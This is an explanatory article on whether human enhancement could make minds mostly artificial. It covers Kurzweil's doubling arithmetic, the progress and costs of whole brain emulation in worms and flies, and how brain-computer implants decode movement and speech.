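# Human enhancement as a path to mostly artificial minds

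## What would it mean for human minds to become mostly artificial?

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond their ordinary range. Some engineers, philosophers and company founders expect it to make human minds mostly artificial, meaning that devices and programs would do most of a person's thinking. Artificial minds would then dominate the future, but they would have grown out of human ones. The biological part of such a mind is the living brain, and the artificial part is whatever devices or programs do some of the same person's thinking.

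Neurons, the brain's working cells, signal to one another in brief electrical pulses, and chemicals usually carry the signal across the synapse, the tiny gap between two neurons. Learning changes the pattern of these connections and the concentrations of the chemicals. As the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), this is why someone who has learned French cannot simply copy it into a friend's head. Computers can quickly copy what they have learned, which is much of the appeal of artificial parts.

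### From an implant to a mind on computers

Ruth, an imagined woman, cannot move her arms or legs after an accident. Surgeons place electrodes in the part of her brain that controls movement, and software turns the firing of neurons there into cursor movements. Noland Arbaugh already moves a cursor this way. He was the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, and Vance profiles him in *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story.

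The rest of Ruth's life is conjecture. Years later she gets a device that sends signals into her brain as well as out of it, and connects it to an AI program. When she gropes for a name, the program supplies it before she notices the gap. Then it begins to hold her plans in memory and work through the steps of her arguments. In old age a stroke destroys some of her brain tissue, and another device takes over what the tissue did. By ninety, most of what happens between her hearing a question and answering it happens on computers. The last of her neurons die during a conversation, and she continues talking.

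Ruth's employer might instead buy an AI system to do her job, and other employers might do the same until AI systems ran nearly everything. Minds on computers would be in charge in that world too, but none of them would ever have been Ruth. Some people would welcome that. In April 2026, Musk testified in court that Google co-founder Larry Page had once called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life (Fortune, 2026). Kurzweil, in a passage that Nautilus quotes, writes instead that "the AIs will become part of us", so that their actions will also be ours.

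Ruth's brother has no implant but consults a chatbot fifty times a day. He belongs in a separate category, though this is less obvious than it looks, because he reads finished answers, whereas Ruth's program does some of the steps by which she arrives at an answer. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks the physical connection matters less than the difference between what a person can do with the technology and without it. Torres, a fierce critic of merging, comes close to agreeing. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) argues that students who hand their critical thinking to AI are already joining it to their minds, and that losing the AI might feel to them like reversible brain damage. When Torres asked a class of 350 whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment, two-thirds raised their hands. That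 is evidence of delegation, but a student who pays a ghostwriter also delegates, and nobody thinks the two of them have become one mind. The distinction between delegating and merging will become less clear if the exchange gets fast enough, but it is clear for present-day chatbots.

### Three meanings of "mostly artificial"

Ruth's story runs together three things that need not change at the same time.

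A mind could be mostly artificial in three senses. The first is material, or how much of the mind runs on chips rather than cells. This matters because owners can copy, speed up and store software, and Kurzweil (2013) observed that nobody today has a backup of the information in their neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The second is computing, or how much of the thinking the biological and artificial parts each do. The third is control, or which part decides what the person does.

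Suppose that at sixty Ruth does 99% of her computing in a distant data centre. By share she is almost wholly artificial. By material the answer depends on whether the data centre counts as part of her, since her skull still holds a living brain and a small device. If her biological part chooses her aims and can turn down anything the program proposes, then control is still biological, and she resembles a minister with a very large civil service. (Ministers do complain that the civil service decides which options reach their desk.)

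The reverse is possible too. A chip could do only a thousandth of Ruth's computing but sit where her choices form, making some neurons fire and keeping others quiet. Electronic devices could already do both to nearby neurons when Kurzweil wrote his 2008 essay. Ruth's mind would still be mostly biological, measured by its material or by its share of the computing, but something other than her biological brain would be making her decisions.

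Control can shift away from people even without a device in the body. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge*, which gave the idea its current name, that "our phones control us and tell us what to do when." He was surely exaggerating, but a feed that steers what people want does take some control away from them.

Once no biological part remains, the better question is whether the mind decides as Ruth would have, because asking which part decides is no longer useful. Forecasters usually talk about share, probably because it is the easiest of the three to measure. Control matters more for anyone who hopes that merging will keep people in charge.

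### The arithmetic of doubling

The best-known argument that human minds will become mostly artificial is in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argues that once machine intelligence is established in the brain, its power will at least double each year, while biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity, so "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will ultimately predominate."

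To see how quickly the artificial share could grow, suppose the artificial part of a person's mind does 1 unit of thinking and the biological part does 99. If the biological part stays constant, then after $n$ yearly doublings the artificial part does $2^n$ units, and its share of the total is $2^n / (2^n + 99)$.

| Years | Artificial units | Biological units | Artificial share |
|---|---|---|---|
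| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 6 | 64 | 99 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 99 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99 | 91% |
| 14 | 16,384 | 99 | 99.4% |

The artificial part passes half of Ruth's total when $2^n$ exceeds 99, after about 6.6 years. It passes 99% when $2^n$ exceeds 99 × 99, or 9,801, after about 13.3 years. Kurzweil illustrates this slow start with a parable of a lake, where lily pads go from covering under 1% of the surface to all of it in seven doublings. The pads crowd out the open water because the lake's area is fixed, but Ruth still has all 99 of her biological units in year fourteen, and her total has grown about 165-fold.

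The weak step is adding the two kinds of thinking together, because that requires a unit that counts the work of both chips and neurons as thinking, and there is no agreed one. Kurzweil uses calculations per second, and in the Scientific American essay he put the human brain at 20 million billion of them. By that measure, Ruth could become 99% artificial by wiring in a big enough computer, even if it only multiplied numbers she had no use for. One could instead measure each part by how much worse she would reason without it, but then the shares need not add up to 100%. If every thought needs both parts, removing either one stops all thought, and it makes no sense to say that one part did most of the thinking.

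The sum also works only if doubling the computing power doubles the thinking. Kurzweil himself calls processing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence in machines, and considers the software more important. The link between the parts must also keep up, or the extra power goes unused. The starting figure of 1% is only an illustration.

Other assumptions matter less. Yearly doubling was too fast by Kurzweil's own later figures. In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar bought some 11,200 times as much as it had eighteen years earlier, in 2005. The two figures agree, since both imply between thirteen and fourteen doublings, whereas yearly doubling would have given a factor of about 260,000. At the slower pace, the artificial part passes half of the total in just under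 nine years and 99% in just under eighteen. The assumption that the biological part is fixed matters even less. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that the brain's limited size keeps people from getting smarter. If he is wrong and some treatment doubles what the biological part can do, then under yearly doubling each milestone arrives exactly one year later.

The 2024 book also suggests that the artificial share of a mind might not have to climb slowly from 1%. Kurzweil now expects people to connect the neocortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. By then, he writes, the non-biological portions of our minds will offer thousands of times the capacity of the biological ones. Engineers would have built the artificial part beforehand, so a person's mind would go from almost entirely biological to more than 99.9% artificial on connection. If so, there is little reason to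 expect that people would have many years to get used to each small step.

### Three routes

Whole brain emulation would create an artificial mind by copying a particular brain's internal workings into a computer model, closely enough that the model behaves as the brain would. A mind that runs on such a model is called an emulation, or an upload. In the most direct version that Kurzweil described in 2008, technicians would take a brain frozen just before death, examine it one very thin slice at a time, record every neuron, connection and chemical concentration, and rebuild the arrangement on a computer. The emulation would be artificial by material and by share from the start, with no mixed stage. If the scan left the brain unharmed, both the original and the copy could claim to be the same person. Kurzweil imagined his copy waking in the machine, delighted that the technology had worked,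 while he was still in his old brain.

A brain-computer interface, the route Ruth starts on, is a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, most current products are medical devices, usually placed in one area of the brain to restore one function, such as speech or cursor control. To become a path to a mostly artificial mind, they would have to carry a large part of a person's thinking back and forth. The doubling sum applies only to this route, because here the two parts work side by side.

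Genetic enhancement changes the biological part of the mind. Embryo selection uses genetic predictions to choose among embryos made by in vitro fertilisation, while gene editing alters the DNA itself. Either might produce people who think better, but they would still think with neurons, so their minds would be biological by all three meanings. Kurzweil, in *Reinventing humanity*, likewise treats genetics as a separate revolution that extends biology and corrects its flaws. Altman mentions a genetically enhanced species, alongside AI, as something that might surpass present-day humans. Genetic enhancement therefore leads to mostly artificial minds only indirectly, if cleverer people go on to develop emulation or better implants, or are better at deciding whether to use them.

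### Where the idea came from

The worry behind much of this history is superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The mathematician I. J. Good described the machine version in 1965, in a passage that Kurzweil reprints. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

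The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would overtake human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. He did not clearly separate merging with machines from being replaced by them. *Mind Children* describes a surgeon moving a conscious patient's mind into a computer layer by layer, but Moravec's *Robot* (1999) calls the robots of the 2040s our "evolutionary heirs", a term that suggests replacement, and says they would share our goals and values. Kurzweil's 2005 book focused on merging instead, and he has kept to its date of 2045 ever since.

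The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated these ideas more soberly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he listed five paths to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the improvement of biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Enhancing people is one of several ways to get there, and it may not be the first to succeed. Two years later the economist Robin Hanson published a book about the economy that emulations might form.

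Altman's essay turned the merge into something to aim for. He thinks that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first. If two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict, so people should want a single team whose members care about one another. The alternative he offers is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

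This is a somewhat persuasive reason to want a merge, but it does little to explain why a merge would bring peace. Humans already belong to one species and fight each other regularly. In a reply that December, Hudson (2017) noted that Altman was assuming the machines would want to bring us with them. Altman also defines the merge loosely, saying it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or a close friendship with a chatbot. The friendship leaves two separate minds, which is the situation he set out to avoid. He has since co-founded a brain-interface company, Merge Labs. In May 2026, as Torres reports, he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

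Musk's case is closer to an argument about alignment, the problem of getting an artificial system to pursue what its makers or users intend. When he confirmed Neuralink's name in a tweet, he cited the "existential risk" of not working on direct brain interfaces, according to Techlife News. In his April 2026 testimony, he described the company's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis". The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* set his account beside Neuralink's website, where the company promises to "restore autonomy to those with unmet medical needs".

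The two purposes can coexist, since a company may well treat patients first and enhance healthy people later, but they require the device to do very different things. A cursor implant transmits a person's intentions to a machine that has none of its own. For symbiosis to make AI safer, human intentions would have to govern a system that might reason better than the person attached to it. Strad asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give anyone full control of it.

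## How would a brain be copied into a computer, and how far has this got?

Whole brain emulation would make a mind artificial all at once, so the quality of the copy matters a great deal. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote a roadmap for the technology in 2008, when it was largely theoretical. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) found that researchers had since become much better at recording brain activity, mapping brains and running models of them. They also estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation.

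### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation, and Zanichelli and colleagues follow them. A simulation can match a brain's outputs by any method, while an emulation must match them by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail.

Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. Suppose the diary is Ruth's. The model could write convincing new entries in her style, but if her brother asked about a childhood holiday she never mentioned in it, the model would probably make something up. An emulation of Ruth would either have the memory or report that it was gone. A diary contains far too little information to reconstruct its writer's brain.

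The biggest disagreement in the field is over how detailed a copy must be. Nobody knows whether a faithful copy needs only neurons and synapses, or also hormones, individual proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore grade models separately on several properties, including how accurate the wiring is, how many kinds of cell the model has, whether its connections change with use, and how finely it divides time. At the high end, a model has a complete and verified wiring map, connections that grow and disappear, and time steps of microseconds. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons.

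In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, one of the report's authors, gives a shorter list of what he thinks any emulation must have: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and chemical systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes as a result of that activity. No existing model has all of these, and one that did could still be a poor copy if its quantities were wrong. Researchers have so far built at best partial brain emulations, which model some of the brain's working principles but fall well short of a whole person.

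### From a brain to a running model

Researchers first record the neurons of a living animal, usually by engineering them to glow when active and filming them through a microscope. They use the recordings to work out how the neurons behave, and later to check the finished model. Recording is already a problem for large brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the neurons apart. In mice the limit is about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain.

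After the animal's death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain. (Whether a person scanned this way would survive as the emulation is a separate question from whether the emulation would behave like them.) Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them.

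A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how they affect each other. Electron microscope images show very little about the synaptic proteins that help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires, so modellers have to infer these properties. If they have recordings of neural activity, they can adjust the model until its activity matches. Otherwise they can borrow values from similar cells, or train the model on a task that the real circuit performs. In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues used this last method to model about 45,000 neurons of the fly's visual system. They wired the model according to the connectome and trained it to detect motion in film clips. Its neurons then showed direction preferences that experimenters had already found in real flies. The model performed worse when they changed the wiring or the signs of the synapses (excitatory or inhibitory).

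Finally, the modellers run the equations and connect them to a real or virtual body. The body turns neural activity into movement and sends back sensations, which depend on how it has just moved. Without a body, a brain model can respond to an input, but the modellers cannot test whether it would steer towards food.

### What a scan would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for human proofreading, Schons reports in Asimov Press. He now thinks that about $100 million and five years could be enough, for three reasons. Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue about twentyfold with a swellable polymer, so light microscopes can do work that used to require electron microscopes. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has developed protein barcodes that make each neuron light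 up in a distinct colour. Google's PATHFINDER software can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

These are real advances, but the $100 million is a forecast. It comes to about $1.40 for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent projects on zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost would have to fall another seventyfold. It has fallen further than that before, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome, but that took about four decades. Even at PATHFINDER's speed, a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or five years with about 170 streams of work running in parallel day and night.

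A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, roughly 2,400 times that of a mouse brain. If twenty fast electron microscopes can image a mouse brain in four years, the mouse takes 80 microscope-years and the human about 192,000. (Wellcome assumed five years for the mouse, which would raise the human figure to 240,000.) The best dense method of expansion microscopy has imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, and a human brain would take about 890,000 microscope-years. Existing optics that collect data 56 times as quickly would reduce this to about 16,000.

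| Method | Microscope-years | Microscopes for a five-year scan | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 192,000 | 38,400 | $19–384 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, current dense method | 890,000 | 178,000 | $36–89 billion |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | 16,000 | 3,200 | $0.6–0.8 billion |

The prices are based on $0.5–10 million for each electron microscope, $200,000–500,000 for each current expansion system and $175,000–250,000 for each faster one. Maintenance could roughly double the cost of electron microscopy, so about $100 billion is a reasonable guess for that route. Finishing the cheapest scan in one year would take 16,000 microscopes, costing about $3–4 billion.

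Nobody has carried out the method in the last row, though it looks inexpensive. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, expansion microscopists have shown enough resolution to trace every neuron in small samples, and have separately imaged whole mouse brains at high speed but lower resolution. The method requires combining the two. Expansion also lets researchers use labels to identify particular proteins, which helps with the inference step, but staining the tissue in several rounds multiplies the imaging time.

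The cost of microscopes is a poor guide to the total cost. By the same arithmetic, a mouse brain would need only one or two of the faster microscopes for five years, at well under $1 million, but Schons's optimistic budget for the mouse is $100 million. Scaling that budget up by volume gives $240 billion for a human brain. Costs per cubic millimetre would presumably fall on a project of that size, but nearly all of the savings would have to come from tissue handling, tracing and storage.

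*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the male fruit fly map, which covers 0.082 cubic millimetres. Imaging it took 13 months on seven electron microscopes of a slower type that gives very fine and even resolution. At that pace, a human brain would take about 110 million microscope-years. Proofreading the fly's 166,691 neurons took about 44 person-years, so 86 billion human neurons would take about 23 million person-years at the same rate. Human neurons are also bigger and more tangled. In the largest human sample so far, one cubic millimetre of cortex, researchers had fully proofread only 104 of roughly 16,000 cells by the time of the 2025 report. Any affordable human scan therefore depends on software that makes almost no mistakes.

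### What it would take to run one

Suppose the scan exists. A fairly detailed model might divide each neuron into five compartments and update everything 10,000 times a second. Each neuron then costs about 3.45 million operations a second and each synapse about 80,000. With 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the total is

$$(8.6\times10^{10})(3.45\times10^{6}) + (1.7\times10^{14})(8\times10^{4}) \approx 1.4\times10^{19}$$

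operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. An H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, manages about 67 trillion operations a second on this sort of work, so the model would need about 200,000 of them.

Most of that computation is unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, and between firings a synapse's state fades predictably, so the computer can wait until a signal arrives and then calculate the change in one step. If neurons fire once a second on average, each synapse needs about 100 operations a second instead of 80,000. The whole model then needs around $3.2\times10^{17}$ operations a second, which fewer than 5,000 chips could provide. Passing signals between thousands of chips would offset some of the saving.

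Memory requirements do not shrink in the same way, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. The wiring, the strengths and the extra variables that let synapses change take up about 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so one emulation needs 37,500 to 62,500 chips to hold the data. Estimates of 10,000 to 40,000 are too low unless the modeller discards synapses. Ten thousand chips hold only 0.8 petabytes, so even a 3-petabyte model would have to lose nearly three-quarters of its data to fit. Most weak synapses may not matter, but nobody has shown this for a detailed brain model.

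Newer hardware helps more than pruning does. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a chip with 288 gigabytes of memory, and about 10,000 to 17,000 of those would be enough. But the count of 170 trillion synapses, about 2,000 per neuron, may be too low. Schons's figures imply 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron, which would require 1.5 to 3 times as much memory.

Machines of roughly this size exist. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips, as Schons describes for Asimov Press. The model ran at 1/120th of real speed, so simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers guessed the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses. The simulation was a useful test of a supercomputer, but with guessed wiring it was not a copy of that person's brain.

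### Worms that crawl

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the obvious animal to emulate first because it has only about 300 neurons and its connectome has been available since 1986. It still hasn't been emulated, which suggests that a connectome alone is not enough.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm with a body and a nervous system to drive it. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals went from the neurons to the body but not back, and the worm could do only basic crawling. In BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, signals travel both ways. It has detailed models of 136 neurons, a soft body with 96 muscles, and simulated fluid to swim through. Zhao and colleagues checked their models of five representative neurons against electrical recordings from real worms, and adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled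 recorded activity. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as real worms do, and removing synapses or the branches of neurons impaired its forward movement.

This is the best worm simulation so far, and it has under half of a real worm's neurons and one main behaviour. It is also not a copy of any particular worm, because its connection strengths came from fitting. That matters less for worms than it would for people, but even genetically identical worms can differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

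The wiring has been of little help partly because it doesn't show all the ways neurons signal to each other. In 2023, Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons with light and watched the others respond, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Models generally leave these chemicals out.

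Simeon and colleagues ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the worms' neurons would do next. The predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the training data divided the error by 1.57. Extending the prediction from 20 time steps to 180 would take nearly five doublings, or about 8,400 worms. Even then, the result would be a simulation by the roadmap's definition.

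### A fly that tastes sugar

The fruit fly has provided the strongest result to date. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, took the connectome of an adult female fly's brain and turned it into a working model of more than 127,000 neurons. They treated every neuron identically. Neuron $i$ has a voltage $v_i$ that drifts back to rest unless input $g_i$ pushes it away, and the input itself fades:

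$$T\frac{dv_i}{dt} = g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}}), \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau}$$

Here $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5 milliseconds. When another neuron fires, $g_i$ rises by 0.275 millivolts for each excitatory synapse between the two, or falls by the same amount for each inhibitory one. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches 7 millivolts above rest. By these equations, a resting neuron fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal at the same instant. Shiu and colleagues fitted only the 0.275 themselves, using what was already known about the feeding circuit.

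They then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and looked at MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube. MN9 fired in all 100 runs. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run of 100. This control shows that the result depends on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the size of the network.

Experiments agreed with 91% of the model's 164 predictions. Each was a fairly narrow prediction about the feeding or grooming circuit, such as whether a certain type of neuron responds to water, or whether silencing it makes a fly less likely to feed. So the 91% figure doesn't measure how much of a fly's overall behavior the model reproduces.

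Most of the 164 came from one experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right 101 times out of 106, or 95%. But guessing "no extension" every time would have been right 92 times, or 87%, because most of these neurons do nothing to the proboscis. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, although it missed 4 of the 14 types that do cause extension. Shiu and colleagues also report an accuracy of 84% without this experiment, which is still remarkable for a model with one fitted number and no training. The model also predicted that a poorly understood class of taste neurons would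 discourage feeding, and tests on live flies confirmed it.

Some of the model's mistakes may come from what it leaves out. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so turning on an inhibitory neuron by itself has no effect. In a real brain, which is always active, the same neuron can silence a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third. This may be why the model got a cell type called Phantom wrong. Another type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model, which has no neuropeptides (slow-acting chemical signals). When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced.

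Even strong stimulation of the sugar neurons activates only 455 of the model's neurons, about 0.4% of the total. The rest are included but do not fire, which is an artefact of the model, and nobody has tested whether most of them would behave correctly.

The 2024 connectome also left out the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord, which controls a fly's legs and wings. Two newer maps include it. The first, which SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes, appeared in Nature in June 2026 and covers about 160,000 neurons. The second, Berg and colleagues' map of a male, was published in a journal on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's announcement, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), emphasises that the map allows male and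 female brains to be compared at the level of synapses.

A "complete" map can still lack many connections. Berg and colleagues are confident that they found essentially every traceable neuron in their male fly, but in their 2025 preprint, only 40.1% of the detected synaptic connections had a proofread neuron at both ends, because many of the finest branches remain unattached fragments. They say this is as good as earlier maps or better. It may well be enough to find the main circuits, since strongly connected neurons share many synapses and a modeller can miss some of them. The gaps would be more worrying in a scan of Ruth if some of her memories depended on the missing connections.

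### A fly with a body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs a co-author of the 2024 fly model, presented a simulated fly in a virtual body. Scientists disputed how much it showed. The important question about any such fly is what produces its movements.

Lifelike movement alone is weak evidence that a brain has been copied. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Vaxenburg and colleagues had already built a virtual fly that walks, flies and makes rapid turns under the control of an ordinary artificial neural network. The network learned by trial and error and by imitating recordings of real flies, without needing any fly's wiring. NeuroMechFly, another virtual fly, walks with the three-legged rhythm of a real one and can follow a scent while avoiding obstacles, also with fairly simple controllers.

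A model of only the fly's brain cannot produce walking through the fly's own circuits, because much of the circuitry for walking is in the nerve cord. Shiu and colleagues chose to model feeding partly because its sensory and motor neurons are both inside the mapped brain, whereas the set of neurons that carry commands down to the body was incomplete. To connect such a model to a body, engineers have to add a controller that converts a few brain signals into coordinated leg movements. The brain model might then determine only whether the simulated fly walks or grooms, while the added controller generates all the leg movements for walking.

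The shuffling test would help settle this. If the virtual fly behaves just as well after someone scrambles its connectome, the connectome was not producing the behavior. The new maps that include the nerve cord should allow a stricter version of the test, in which the mapped circuits drive the muscles and nobody needs to supply a gait.

### Why learning is the hardest gap

Shiu and colleagues' simulated fly learns nothing from tasting sugar, however often it does so, because its synapses keep the strengths that the modellers gave them. Synapse strengths are also fixed in most other brain models, including BAAIWorm. Real flies, by contrast, remember which rivals beat them and which females rejected them.

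An emulation of Ruth with fixed synapses might hold a conversation for a few minutes, because brain activity can sustain a thought for a short time. Once that activity died away, she would forget the conversation. She would still have her old memories, if the scan had captured them, but she could not form new ones. It would be strange to call this a continuation of her life, even if everything she said was in character.

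To fix this, modellers need rules for how synapses change, and the changes happen at several speeds. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for a second or so after use. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours, and synapses appear and disappear over days and weeks. Biologists understand the slower changes less well. These involve more of the cell's machinery, including the processes that switch on genes and make new proteins.

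A scan cannot supply these rules, because it shows every synapse at one moment and not how it changed over time. To learn the rules directly, someone would have to watch the same synapses across a living brain for days. The microscopes that show synapses best work on dead tissue, so they can capture only one moment. Biologists can stimulate neurons in a dish and measure what happens, but the artificial patterns they use may not resemble the signals a neuron receives in a working brain.

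Small errors could also matter a lot. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedative, impair the formation of new memories without stopping people from talking or walking. A slightly wrong learning rule might do something similar, or might gradually change an emulation's moods and personality. A short test would be unlikely to catch the damage, because the emulation would start out like the original person and change over time.

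The best reply to this problem is that scientists may only have to solve it once. People's wiring differs a great deal because it records a lifetime of experience, but they have the same kinds of neurons with mostly the same molecular machinery, so the rules may be the same for everyone. Researchers could spend years working out these rules, at a large shared expense, and then apply them to any scanned brain, whereas doing this work separately for each person would be impossible. The expense depends on how many measurements they need, and nobody knows whether that is closer to a million or a hundred million. Growing a neuron, stimulating it, preserving it and reading out its state might cost $30–100, so a million measurements would cost up to about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost up to $10 billion.

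Zanichelli and colleagues propose something similar across species. Researchers would learn how structure determines function in worms, fish larvae and flies, where they can measure nearly everything in the same animal, and then use what they learn to fill in the gaps for mammals. This is a sensible way to find out which details matter, but the rules themselves are less certain to transfer, since many worm neurons do not fire in the pulses that ours use.

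The claim that learning rules are the same for everyone is also only roughly true. Genetic differences, hormones, sleep and stress all affect how people learn. If researchers could derive the rules from molecular simulations, they might adjust them for Ruth by reading her genome, but rules derived from cells in a dish might require new experiments on cells with her genetic variants. If emulations shared the same rules, an error that took a year to appear could affect every emulation already running.

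## Could implants join a brain to AI closely enough to extend its thinking?

An implant adds to the brain without replacing it, so engineers can build something useful without understanding most of what the brain does. Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink alone had more than thirty participants. So far, these people mostly use their implants for things other people do with their hands and mouths.

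### Four degrees of joining

Implants could link a brain to a computer at four levels of closeness. At the loosest, a person controls a device, such as a cursor or a robotic arm. At the second, she converses with an AI by thinking a request, which the AI answers or acts on. The third goes much further, because the AI would supply memories or judgements that she would experience as things she had remembered or worked out herself. At the closest level, a device replaces brain tissue, taking over the work of neurons that have died or been surgically removed.

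Brain implants let people control devices, but mostly in trials. One exception is NEO, which lets paralysed people control a robotic glove and which China's regulator approved for the market in March 2026. Neuralink has tried a prototype for conversing with an AI with one participant. Nobody has built a device that supplies memories or judgements, or an artificial replacement for part of a human brain, although some memory experiments come closer than one might expect.

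The biggest gap is between conversing with an AI and having it supply memories. If Ruth thinks a request to an AI and reads the reply on a screen, she is doing what her brother does with his chatbot, but without a keyboard. For that, her implant only needs to read her brain. To make a forgotten name come to her, it would also have to write to her brain.

### How an implant reads

When a neuron fires, the voltage just outside it changes for about a millisecond. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre can detect this change, called a spike. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the brain. The threads usually go into the motor cortex, the area that controls voluntary movement, because neurons there keep firing even when an injury stops their signals from reaching the muscles.

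Software counts the spikes at each electrode over, say, a fiftieth of a second. Let $x_t$ be the list of counts and $v_t$ the velocity that the participant wants the cursor to have. The simplest decoder estimates one from the other with a weighted sum:

$$v_t = W x_t + b$$

To find the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, engineers ask the participant to try to move a hand towards targets on a screen. They know where the targets are, so they know roughly what $v_t$ should have been, and they choose the weights that bring the estimates closest to it. Newer decoders use neural networks instead of a sum, but most are still trained on attempts whose goal the engineers know. According to Tesla Mag (2026), which draws on Neuralink's own reports, participants stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes and the cursor goes where they want.

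Speech works similarly. A person who tries to say "p" produces a recognisable pattern in the motor cortex even if her lips don't make the sound, as the surgeon Matthew Willsey explains in News India Times' *She lost her voice*. The decoder estimates which phonemes, or speech sounds, she is attempting, and a language model turns them into words. In effect, the software looks for the sentence $w$ that best fits two requirements at once:

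$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_w \; P(x \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Here $P(x \mid w)$ is how well the sentence $w$ explains the recorded signals $x$, and $P(w)$ is how likely anyone is to say that sentence. The second term lets the software correct errors caused by noisy signals, much as autocorrect fixes typing. But if the signals are weak, the software's choice of sentence depends mostly on this term.

Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 records magnetic fields from outside the skull, which avoids surgery but gives much poorer signals. In a test with nine healthy volunteers, adding a language model cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong letters from 28% to 31%, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. The model writes fluent sentences whether or not the signal supports them. When one volunteer typed a sentence about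 cars, it produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". A user who sees the text can correct it, but somebody listening to a synthetic voice could not tell that the sentence came from the software rather than the user.

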